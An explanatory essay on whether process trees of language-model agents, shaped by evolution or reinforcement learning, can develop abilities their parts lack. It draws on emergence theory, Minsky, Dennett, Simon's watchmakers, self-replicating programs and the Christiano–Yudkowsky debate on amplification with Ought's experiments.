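# Can intelligence emerge from recursive processes under selection, and how would we know?

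## What a tree of processes is, and what it would mean for intelligence to emerge from one

In a process tree, one process splits a task into subtasks, hands them to other processes and combines their results. Those other processes may do the same. A process can be almost anything that takes a task and returns a result, such as a subroutine, a clerk, or a language model running as an agent (a program that works towards a goal in steps). Offices and computer programs have long had this shape. Interest has revived because AI developers now build trees with a language model at every node, and train the models to use the trees well. The open question is whether such a tree, under selection for what works, can gain an ability that nobody programmed and that none of its processes has.

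Suppose a process receives the task of planning a five-day trip to Portugal for two people on a fixed budget. It starts three more processes, one to find flights, one to find hotels and one to draw up an itinerary. The flight and hotel processes each search and return an answer. The itinerary process starts two processes of its own, one for Lisbon and one for Porto, merges their suggestions into a schedule and returns it. The first process, at the top of the tree, checks everything against the budget and writes the plan.

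The process that holds the original task is the root. The flight, hotel, Lisbon and Porto processes are leaves, since each solves its subtask without delegating. The itinerary process sits between them, delegating subtasks and combining the results. The tree has a depth of two, meaning two levels of delegation between the root and the lowest leaves. This tree is flawed because the hotel process depends on which nights are spent in which city, and the itinerary process decides that. A root that starts both at once may get back a Lisbon hotel for a night in Porto, even if every leaf does its work well.

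Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, illustrate their agents with a similar travel-planning tree, and their system needs little machinery to build one. The model writes short Python programs, which can call a function that launches a new copy of the model on a subtask. The parent writes the subtask's description, and each copy starts with an empty context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. The parent can run its children one after another when one needs another's answer, or in parallel when they are independent. Fixed limits on depth and steps keep the tree from growing forever. The model creates a new tree for each task rather than following one designed in advance. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, call a system recursive when every node runs the same model in this way, and they distinguish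 three jobs that model must do: decomposing problems, solving them, and evaluating whether delegated work succeeded. A tree can also mix different models.

### Selection, and what it acts on

Selection pressure is any procedure that keeps or strengthens variants that score better. In process trees, it is usually evolution or reinforcement learning.

Evolution works on a population. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) evolved a small coordinator that directs seven larger language models. At each turn, the coordinator picks one model and assigns it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. Fewer than 20,000 numbers govern these choices, and evolution changed only those numbers, not the seven models. In each generation, the algorithm made about 32 slightly altered versions of the numbers, scored each version by how often the final answer was correct, and averaged the versions, giving better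 ones more weight, to produce the parent of the next generation.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single model. Gandhi and colleagues run several trees on the same task, compare each process's score with the average score of the roots in the other runs, and adjust the model's weights to make choices from processes that score above that average more likely. If trips turn out better when the root waits for the itinerary before booking hotels, waiting becomes more common without anyone having to write it as a rule.

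Selection can act on the parts, on the wiring between them, or on the rule for delegating. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}), where Γ is the architecture that connects the nodes, and node *i* has a model ψᵢ, a context Cᵢ (its prompt and memory) and tools Wᵢ. Selection on the parts alters ψ, C or W, and selection on the wiring alters Γ. Some methods, such as *TCP-MCP* (2026), do both at once. It treats prompts and connections as one "genome", on the grounds that an agent's behaviour depends on the messages it receives as well as on its own instructions. *BOAD* (2025) selects which sub-agents make up a hierarchy by giving more trials to candidates that have helped their teammates. The resulting teams beat hand-designed ones on a benchmark of real software faults.

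Xu and colleagues evolved the rule for delegating and left the parts alone, so any gain had to come from the coordination. Gains in the recursive systems are harder to explain, because a single set of weights holds both the skill of the leaves and the rule for delegating. If a trained tree plans better trips, it may have learned to split the task better, or its leaves may have become better at searching. One way to find out is an ablation, which means removing one component to see what depended on it. Here, that would mean running the trained model without letting it delegate and measuring how much of the gain remains.

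### Four versions of the claim

The claim is that a process tree under selection pressure can develop, at its root, an ability that nobody programmed and that none of its processes has alone.

Two phrases in that sentence need care. "Nobody programmed" must refer to the means of getting the result, since someone asked for the result by choosing the score. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) observe in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because someone designed or trained them to show the behaviour in question. A designer who scores trips on cost and comfort has asked for good trips, but hasn't supplied a way to find them. "Alone" raises a question about resources. One process that runs for a minute will look weak beside a tree of six that each run for a minute, but the tree has used more compute. Only a comparison at matched compute,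 where each side can use the same total computation, shows whether the tree form itself contributed anything.

People who say that trees become more than their parts may mean any of the following.

1. The whole is more reliable than its parts. Several processes look up the same fare, the root takes the majority answer, and one careless leaf no longer spoils the plan.
2. The whole solves longer tasks. Gandhi and colleagues tested their agents on game transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens (word fragments), using a model they could train with a window of only 32,000. One agent with that window cannot read such a transcript through. A tree can, by giving each child a chunk.
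3. The whole has a kind of ability that the parts lack. Suppose the tree begins to notice that moving Porto a day earlier makes both the flight and the hotel cheaper, and that no single process ever finds such a trade, even with all the data and the same computation.
4. The whole is generally intelligent. It copes with unfamiliar problems of many sorts, well beyond the ones that selection rewarded.

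Evidence for one version gives little support to the next. A majority vote can make a tree very reliable at looking up fares and leave it unable to do anything else, and a tree that reads a transcript ten times longer may be doing the same reading ten times. Most of the disagreement is about the third version, because it is the weakest claim that involves something new in kind.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend the fourth in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that transformative intelligence has always come from social organisation and will again. They describe an agent that meets a hard problem and spawns a society of copies, whose members spawn societies in turn, in "a recursive descent into collective deliberation". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) more cautiously suggests that raising the collective intelligence of a group of AIs may be easier than improving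 the individual models, but that the returns may diminish quickly.

### What "emergence" means

The modern discussion of emergence owes much to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), in which a physicist disputes the idea that only the study of fundamental laws is fundamental science. Anderson accepted that everything obeys those laws, but thought it was a mistake to infer that someone who knows them can reconstruct the world from them.

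One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out some 30 billion times a second, so in its steady state the molecule favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist can learn almost nothing useful about the large ones from the symmetry that governs the small ones. Similarly, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did.

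By analogy, understanding each process in a tree completely may not be enough to predict what a thousand of them will do together. The analogy should not be taken much further, because selection plays no part in ammonia or in a superconductor, and Anderson doubted that the way complexity appears in simple physical systems has any useful parallel in biological and cultural ones. Still, Anderson speculated that what lies beyond crystals and information-bearing molecules might be hierarchy, specialisation of function, or both.

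The philosopher Mark Bedau gives a sharper definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system of small parts, a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next, and the outside conditions, including the starting state. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. The definition also covers systems with randomness, because Bedau counts each random event as another outside condition, so it can apply to language models, which usually choose their words partly at random.

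Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once by the same rule. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. The "glider", a pattern of five living cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, although the rule contains nothing about movement. This can be confirmed with pencil and paper in a few minutes. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads outwards, produces gliders and debris, and stabilises after 1,103 steps. Bedau knew of no way to get that result except by running the pattern. There can be no general shortcut, because Conway proved that Life patterns can form a universal computer. A method for deciding whether any given pattern ever stabilises would therefore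 also decide whether any given program ever halts, which no algorithm can do.

Bedau gives a second example, which depends on selection. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated agents search a grid for resources. Those that find enough reproduce, and their genes for behaviour mutate. Bedau and colleagues added a gene that sets each agent's own mutation rate. In their simulations, the rates fell until they clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, while the population grew more efficient at gathering resources. When the experimenters scrambled every behavioural gene at once, mutation rates rose sharply, then fell again after the population had relearned how to gather resources. The programmers supplied the gene for mutation rate, but they did not program the rate to rise when existing behaviours stopped working.

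Critics object that "only by simulation" describes the limits of our knowledge more than the system itself. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer this objection. Bedau replied that even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to go through the steps. For process trees, a more pressing problem seems to be that the definition is too broad. Nobody knows how to work out a large model's answer to a hard question without running the model or something equivalent to it. By that standard, a single leaf already shows weak emergence, and so does a tree that plans trips badly. Someone who claims that a tree has a new ability therefore has to show more. They could show that it meets the five conditions Krakauer and colleagues set for emergence, or they could measure synergy, the information about an outcome that the parts carry jointly and none carries alone.

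The philosopher David Chalmers warned in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006) that the word "emergence" covers two quite different concepts. An earlier version, *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), defines both. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles at the lower level. Gliders are only weakly emergent, because the rule and the starting pattern determine everything about them. Chalmers saw consciousness as the only clear case of strong emergence. Chalmers's account of weak emergence depends on what an observer expects, so a tree's new skill could stop being emergent once engineers got used to it. Bedau's account is a better starting point for a test because it doesn't depend on an observer's expectations.

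Most claims about AI require only weak emergence, because they concern performance, such as whether the tree finds the cheaper trip, the bug or the proof. Every step towards the answer is an ordinary computation, and anyone with the weights, the inputs and the random choices could replay it from the leaves to the root. Even an ability that none of the parts has can be deduced this way. Strong emergence would become relevant if someone claimed that the tree was conscious and also accepted Chalmers's view of consciousness. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and noted that its defenders kept citing the same 25-year-old papers.

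Chalmers also shows that lacking a property in every part is too weak a test for emergence. File cabinets and decks of cards pass it, and so does the Portugal plan, since no single leaf wrote it. Chalmers instead requires complex, interesting function that results from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways, so that "something stupid buys you something smart". Trees of language models fit this definition awkwardly. Their leaves may be combined in simple ways, but each leaf is a large trained network that can already plan a passable holiday by itself.

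### Accumulated competence, and a working definition of intelligence

The rival explanation for a tree that performs well is accumulated competence, in which the whole's performance comes from adding, repeating or checking what the parts can already do. For example, if a calculator that can only add is given hundreds of other functions one at a time, each improvement can be explained by the function just added. Krakauer and colleagues use calculators to separate capability from intelligence. A calculator has many efficient, engineered functions, but it draws no analogies between them and has no simple way to modify one rule into a new capability. In 1875 the English writer George Henry Lewes made a similar distinction between "resultants", which are sums or differences of the forces at work, and "emergents", which are neither.

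The evolved coordinator's scores illustrate accumulated competence. Xu and colleagues computed a ceiling for their system by counting a question as solved if at least one of the single models answered it correctly. The coordinator came close to that ceiling on three of four benchmarks. A dispatcher that always sent each question to the right model would score exactly at the ceiling, so a score just below it is no reason to suppose a new ability. The coordinator could still have one, since it might have solved a few questions that every model failed and missed others that some model solved. Only a question-by-question comparison would show whether it did.

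It is hard to draw a clear boundary between combining old abilities and having a new one. A calculator that can chain its functions can compute things that no single button computes, and chaining is most of what a process tree does. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and enthusiasts is about whether a long enough chain of old abilities ever amounts to a new one.

Judging the fourth version of the claim also requires a definition of intelligence. A working definition, close to the one Krakauer and colleagues defend, is the capacity to solve varied new problems with little time, energy and instruction. The requirement that the problems be varied and new excludes calculators. Because the definition also counts the resources used, a tree that solves twice as many problems with a thousand times the computation may have become less intelligent, even though it is more capable.

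Not everyone accepts this. Gao and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as better-than-human performance across a wide array of tasks, and don't mention cost. Evans and colleagues deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and regard human intelligence as already a property of groups. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They write that the accounting system "was functionally more intelligent than he was". Krakauer and colleagues would presumably ask whether that system could do any other task.

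## The view that mindless parts, nested and selected, can add up to intelligence

The people most confident that selection can produce intelligence from nested, mindless parts say it has already done so at least once. A human brain consists of cells, none of which can plan a trip, and natural selection arranged them. They think intelligence comes from how parts are arranged, and they expect arrangements other than brains to work too.

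### Builder, and the dwarf in the chess machine

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the view its best-known form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the prologue, he proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, each doing something too simple to need thought. He calls them agents, though they are much simpler than today's language-model agents.

The running example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers but does no physical work itself. It only turns on three other agents, Begin, Add and End, as Minsky explains in *Hierarchies*, a later section of the book. Add turns on Find, Put and Get, which rely on agents such as Move and Grasp, and so on down to the agents that work the muscles of the arm and hand. Together they form a process tree with Builder at the root and the muscle agents as leaves.

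The agents' jobs are harder than they look. An agent called See must recognise a block of any colour or size, even in bad light and with half of it hidden. Move must steer the arm without hitting the tower or the child's face. Find must not choose a block that is holding up the top of the tower, so it has to interpret the scene in terms of the goal, which sounds a lot like understanding. In *The World of Blocks*, Minsky's rule is to replace any agent that has to do something complicated with a group of agents that do simpler things, checking at every step that none of them "is, itself, intelligent".

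The rule exists because a theory that explains thinking by parts that already think is circular. Minsky compares such a theory to a nineteenth-century machine that, as Edgar Allan Poe revealed, played chess only because a dwarf inside it knew how.

None of Builder's parts knows how to build a tower, yet Builder consists only of those parts. Minsky answers that we need to describe how the parts are related as well as what each one does, and that Builder has two correct descriptions. It knows how to build towers when seen from outside, and is a few switches that turn one another on and off when seen from inside. A car's steering wheel can also be described in two ways, as what the driver uses to change direction and as the shaft, gear and rod that a mechanic sees.

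On this account, it is ordinary for a whole to have an ability that its parts lack, since every working mechanism does. Producing an interesting ability is the hard part, and Minsky did not claim that Builder had one. Builder follows fixed steps, cannot choose which agent does which job, and cannot cope with accidents.

### Less clever at every level

The philosopher Daniel Dennett faced the same worry in the form of a regress. If a person sees because a little man in the head, a homunculus, looks at an image, then someone has to explain how the homunculus sees, and putting a smaller one inside him doesn't help. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes the reply he had given thirty years earlier in *Brainstorms*. An AI programmer first divides a task among homunculi that evaluate, remember and oversee. The programmer then divides each of these into smaller and less clever homunculi,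 until the remaining ones only have to pick the larger of two numbers when told to. A machine can do that, so the regress stops.

Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* sets out the conditions that an explanation of intelligence by mindless parts is supposed to meet. The parts must have different and simpler abilities than the whole, and they must be divided further until nothing mental remains.

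The recursive systems in Gandhi et al. and Lyu et al. break these conditions at the first level below the root. Every node runs the same model, so each part has the same abilities as the root and, by Minsky's rule, already contains the intelligence to be explained.

How much it matters that the parts be less intelligent than the whole depends on what one wants to explain. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, imagines surgeons finding clever little men inside someone's head. The discovery would explain well how that person avoids walking into walls, but not what seeing is. Figdor goes further and argues that parts need not be stupider than the whole. A machine can lift boxes because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and researchers have applied one mathematical model of learning both to whole animals and to groups of neurons.

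So an account of a tree can still explain something when its leaves are clever, but the tree's success is then no evidence that mindless parts can add up to intelligence. If a tree of language models plans an excellent trip, that is at most evidence that fairly clever parts can add up to something cleverer, and the brain is a much less direct precedent for that.

In 2008 Dennett still thought the regress argument basically right, but he regretted having described the homunculi as a committee, because the word suggested a cooperative bureaucracy with clear reporting lines. He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, whereas a computer gives every circuit the power it needs. The winning neurons are those that gain influence in their networks. If he is right, the brain, the one system everyone agrees is intelligent, has constant competition among its parts and no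 formal hierarchy. A tree in which a root hands out subtasks looks more like the committee picture he gave up.

### Why nesting helps selection

Showing that a mind can be taken apart does not explain how it was put together. The economist Herbert Simon addressed that question in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he answers a call he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

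Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added. To finish a watch, Tempus must add 1,000 parts without interruption, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. Hora needs to add only ten to finish an assembly, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. Tempus therefore makes about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly. He also loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, roughly 100 parts against 5. But Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), and Tempus only one. Simon multiplies the ratios, 20,000 × 20 ÷ 111, and concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

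This shortcut overstates Hora's advantage in the story. Most of Hora's time goes into assemblies that succeed, and those take ten parts each, not five. The expected number of additions needed to get *n* in a row without interruption is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.01. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million additions per watch, while Hora needs 10.6 per assembly, or roughly 1,170 per watch. The true ratio is closer to 2,000. Simon warned against taking the figure seriously, though he suspected that it understated the advantage of hierarchy in nature.

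The advantage also depends heavily on how often the builders are interrupted. If the probability of an interruption falls to one in a thousand, Tempus needs only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, because he needs 1,000 additions and Hora needs 1,110. Nesting saves time when the object has many parts compared with the number its builder can expect to add before being interrupted.

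Simon's argument does not require a watchmaker, so it can also apply to evolution. Parts meet by chance, most combinations fall apart, and the stable ones last long enough to become parts of something bigger. The time needed to evolve a complex form depends on how many stable intermediate forms exist and how they are distributed. If stable forms exist at every level, each made from *s* smaller pieces, Simon expects each level to take about as long as the last. The total time for a system of *n* elements then grows with the number of levels, log *n* to the base *s*, which is three for the watch.

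Simon saw problem solving as selection of the same kind, in which signs of progress play the role of stable subassemblies. A burglar who blindly tries combinations on a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 will do. In a process tree, the equivalent of a click would be a score that improves when one subtask goes better. If the score registers only a perfect trip, so that nine good decisions out of ten earn no more than none, the search is blind however neatly the tree divides the work.

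Simon explains how nested systems form, but not how selection can later modify one without changing thousands of small parts at once. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the biologist Michael Levin propose an answer in Scientific American's *New Clues about the Origins of Biological Intelligence* (2022). They argue that biological modules have a few trigger points that switch on the whole module, so evolution can reuse a module by changing only what triggers it. In one experiment they describe, activating as few as two neurons in a mouse's brain triggered a visual perception and the associated behaviour. In other work, a simple electrical pattern caused cells on a tadpole's gut to build an eye. The counterpart in software is a function call, which lets a parent use everything below a node without knowing how it works.

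Two features of Simon's account limit how far it supports delegation. First, Simon calls any system hierarchic if its subsystems have subsystems of their own, whether or not one of them is in charge, so a book and a diamond both qualify. Second, the watchmaker argument favours building in stable pieces but doesn't bear on whether a boss should assign the work.

The pieces must also be nearly independent. Simon illustrated this with a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms still differ for days. One can therefore study each room by itself at first, and later needs only one thermometer per room. Simon found this pattern throughout nature, but noted that only a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems have it. The Portugal trip lacks it because the hotel process needs the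 exact nights from the itinerary, not an average.

### Intelligence as a society

Evans and colleagues extend the argument from the parts of a mind to groups of minds. They claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a new social unit of thought instead of a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone reconstructing all of it, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over longer periods than any participant could. On this view, large language models continue the series because they learn from the written record of that social thinking.

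Evans and colleagues therefore argue that the way to more powerful AI is to compose richer societies. A society, in their view, needs roles that outlast whoever fills them, such as the judge and attorneys in a courtroom. It also needs specialisation and structured disagreement, since they regard conflict as a resource. They see the conversation-like reasoning found inside single models as an early, crude version of such a society. They complain that AI researchers have made almost no use of a century of research on how team size, hierarchy and norms affect what groups achieve.

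The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Agüera y Arcas (2025), one of its proponents, writes in an essay on the book *What Is Intelligence?* that the demands of life in larger and more complex groups drove dramatic brain growth in several lineages, including bats, birds, whales and primates. On this account, social life selected for better individual brains, which are the parts of the group. Writing and bureaucracy are better cases because they extended what people could do together without waiting for bigger brains. The gains of a trained process tree are similarly ambiguous, since they could come from better parts or from how the parts work together.

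Agüera y Arcas also argues that other creatures are unusually hard to predict because they are predicting you in return. This mutual modelling makes teaching, negotiation, the division of labour and deceit possible. He guesses that cooperation mattered more than deceit, since selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. But the flight and hotel processes in the Portugal tree never interact. Adding more levels to such a tree would not introduce mutual modelling, which may be what made social animals clever.

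### Merging replicators

In a 2026 interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, Agüera y Arcas argues that random mutation alone does not explain why life becomes more complex over time, but that merging, which biologists call symbiogenesis, does, because simple things must exist before they can combine. He counts multicellular bodies, beehives and human culture as examples, and argues that larger brains and larger AI models are more capable because they bring more parts together. The last step is loose, because a growing diamond also gains parts without becoming more capable.

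In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put random programs into a "soup" and let them act on one another. Nobody scored the programs, yet some that copied themselves tended to appear, even without background mutation. One version, BFF, holds 64-byte strings. At each step, the computer picks two strings at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program that can overwrite itself, and then separates the halves.

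At first, the researchers noticed self-replicators only after these had taken over the soup. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Agüera y Arcas, built a detector for individual replicators. It runs a program next to random data five times in a row, in several parallel chains, and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive. This let them test whether interaction between programs produced the first replicator faster than chance alone would have.

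| Search method | Programs tested, on average, before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| New random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random strings, bytes drawn as often as the soup writes them | 1.7 million |
| New random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further helpful byte value favoured | 94,000 |
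| Mutating 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100, with the most helpful mix | 990,000 |

The soup beats blind chance, and by a wide margin when chance can change only a few bytes at a time. Random choice from a sensible mix of bytes, however, easily beats the soup. The soup appears to achieve something by shifting the mix of bytes towards useful ones, but a person could get a better mix by choosing at random from a list of the instructions.

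In a further experiment, Knierim and colleagues tested nesting directly. They define a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that had never been copied together before. Merged strings can merge again, so the mergers form a tree with a measurable depth. The team cancelled every interaction that would have exceeded a set depth. Self-replicators still arose, and only somewhat more slowly even with a limit of two, but they no longer took over the soup. Limiting the number of distinct ancestors a string could have gave the same result. When copying was forbidden and programs could alter bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40 per cent of very long runs still produced a replicator. The team concluded that composition is not needed for discovering self-replicators in this system. They still think biology makes powerful use of recombination, but no longer regard BFF as a good model of it.

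This deprives the view of its clearest demonstration that merging creates new functions. It doesn't refute Simon's argument, because a minimal copying program in BFF takes about four bytes and, like a watch with four parts, needs no subassemblies. Nesting could still matter for larger functions, and evolution experiments with digital organisms give more direct evidence about those.

### What the brain proves

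The regress argument seems sound. Anyone who accepts that brains are intelligent and that single neurons are not has accepted that some arrangement of mindless parts is enough for intelligence. Someone who rejects this conclusion would have to claim that single neurons think, or that a mind needs something beyond its physical parts and their relations.

Minsky wrote that agents yield true intelligence when joined "in certain very special ways". The brain shows that some arrangement of mindless parts works, but not how rare such arrangements are or whether delegation down a deep tree is one of them. Minsky himself warned that relations between mental agents are not always strictly hierarchical, and he suspected that much of the mind's power comes from the messy ways they cross-connect.

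The brain also doesn't show that selection will find a good arrangement in a reasonable time. By Minsky's count, evolution took about a billion years, and it had living, reproducing intermediates to build on at every stage. Developers who train process trees have far less time, but they start with leaves that can already read, write and program. That makes a useful tree more likely, but it also makes it harder to attribute the intelligence to the tree rather than to its leaves.

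Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues defend a version of this view in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They propose building systems from deliberately limited agents, arguing that groups of cells and groups of workers can do what no single member can. They accept that such systems will have less general capability for the same computation. Their main worry is the orchestrator, the agent that splits the task and assigns the pieces. They warn that if this job requires a fully general agent with access to everything, the design has "reintroduced the monolith at a higher level".

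Before dividing the work for the trip to Portugal, someone has to notice that hotels depend on the itinerary, and noticing this takes much of what we would want to call intelligence. Minsky's rule would require a further set of simpler processes that together learn to divide tasks well. The recursive language-model systems have no such set, and their root relies on what the model learned before anyone put it in a tree.

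## The view that a tree can only organise the ability its parts already have

Sceptics think the whole tree relies on earlier training, as the root does. In their view, a tree organises ability that its parts already have and never creates any. They accept that organisation matters, since a well-run office gets through more work than the same clerks would without a system. But they doubt that dividing up work can produce an understanding that no clerk has, or that hiring more clerks will keep allowing the office to solve harder problems.

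Some also distrust the comparison with human societies. Petter Holme replies to Evans and colleagues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that by now the two might cancel out. Holme thinks nobody knows whether they do, and would prefer that people stop arguing from human society. The two best-developed sceptical arguments don't depend on the comparison. One came from a thought experiment about an unlimited tree of people, and the other is based on measurements of AI agents working in parallel.

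### A man who can consult himself

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He wanted a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment" that could serve as a target for AI systems.

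Readers asked how the recursion ends, since nobody does any work if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. A commenter called Vaniver suggested that Hugh should answer the question if he can, and otherwise split it, consult the machine about each piece and combine the replies. Suppose Hugh can't prove a conjecture but sees that three lemmas (smaller results) would be enough. He asks for those. The copy who receives the first lemma can't prove it either, and asks for three smaller ones. Eventually some copy can prove what it was asked to, and the proofs are passed back up. HCH is a process tree with the same person at every node. Its branches don't share their work, so copies may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

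Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what such a tree could achieve with ten levels, and ten questions and one day of thinking per person. Christiano guessed that it could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The guess assumes that copies can also pass pointers, which are references to other copies or to stored material. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that a copy can use a pointer to send follow-up questions to an agent that has already worked on something.

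The reason for this optimism is that a tree of that size contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years, which is more than any physicist has had. But nobody in the tree thinks for more than a day, and cousin_it objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. If Christiano is right, the tree would arrive at a theory that none of its members had time to understand, so it would have a kind of ability that its parts lack.

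Nobody can run a tree like this, so Christiano's practical version trains a model to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model. He pointed out that such a system can't be more capable than the predictor it uses, because every answer is one of the predictor's outputs. The predictor could still be far more capable than the person it imitates.

### The clerks and the program they carry out

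Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's answers. He worried mainly about safety, particularly whether a tree of well-meaning people would itself be well-meaning. That worry rests on a doubt about how the tree could be clever.

Yudkowsky pictures people who live for one day, pass messages around and have no idea of the whole, and calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written rules. Searle denied that anything in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand it, so he accepts that a whole may have an ability that its parts lack. He objects that this ability comes from the rules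 and the person contributes nothing to it. The person could be a transistor or, in his image, an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

Yudkowsky also asked whether a tree of people who know only arithmetic, but are bright enough to reach algebra by the end of their single day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives, the rates at which slopes change. A teacher can explain a second derivative by comparing it to acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus understand the method well enough to design anything with it. He thought people without calculus would be very unlikely to invent such a comparison. On his view, some understanding can't be divided into pieces that fit into a day. He wasn't sure that a tree of one-day people with an IQ of 90 would ever invent the wheel.

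Yudkowsky also made an argument about feedback. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, improves by searching ahead through possible moves and training its network on what the search finds, and the rules of Go determine who won. Suppose instead that a network's moves get better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a second network to imitate the first one's later states, and running it for longer, won't get past this point, because no outside score distinguishes better play from worse. A tree of people answering open questions has no outside score either. He concluded that the method works only if whatever is at the nodes could become very smart by itself, given enough time.

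Christiano largely agreed that a tree does no better than one person who can think for as long as necessary, but he expected even people with only a short time to think to converge on good enough answers. He traced the dispute to "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks where they would predict different outcomes.

The strongest form of the sceptical view, that a whole can never do what its parts can't, is false. Computer science has shown that simple parts can carry out any computation if there are enough of them and they have enough memory. Ought, a non-profit that set out to test Christiano's ideas, confirmed this for trees of questions. Ought (2018) describes how the programmer Derek Elkins used question-answering to build an evaluator for the lambda calculus, a minimal notation that can express any program. Once a person had answered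 the questions that arose for two short expressions, the system could evaluate all others without human help. So if a generally intelligent program exists, a large enough tree of clerks can run it.

But Elkins's result also supports Yudkowsky's view. Elkins already knew how the evaluator worked, and the tree only carried it out. Finding a program is much harder than running one. If the 1.1 billion people in Christiano's tree tried one program each, they could cover every program 30 bits long, which is slightly shorter than the smallest self-copying program in BFF. Finding anything longer requires either good guesses or a score that improves along the way, like the clicks of Simon's defective safe.

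In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works although people fundamentally can't understand it. So the dispute is about whether dividing a task into pieces that each worker understands leads to the right program, and how efficiently. Christiano thought that being even ten times slower than competing AI projects would almost certainly doom his approach.

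### What happened when people split problems

Ought began testing the idea with volunteers instead of copies. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from AI organisations built trees, mostly to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most sessions, each person had about 90 seconds per piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours with a tree, so the groups finished only a few.

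In a second project, 98 people signed up to solve mathematical programming puzzles in a chain. Each worked for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four, but spent only 47 hours in total, a little over an hour per puzzle. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and Ought found it hard to tell which failures came from dividing up the work. Ought concluded that dividing up thought seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

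By 2019, when it published *What we do and why*, Ought had switched from producing answers to judging them, partly because any interesting task had needed an enormous tree. In the new game, two experts gave rival accounts of an album review, and a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to find out which expert was lying. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of answers went to a new judge who faced the same problem. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and the root question was never answered. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

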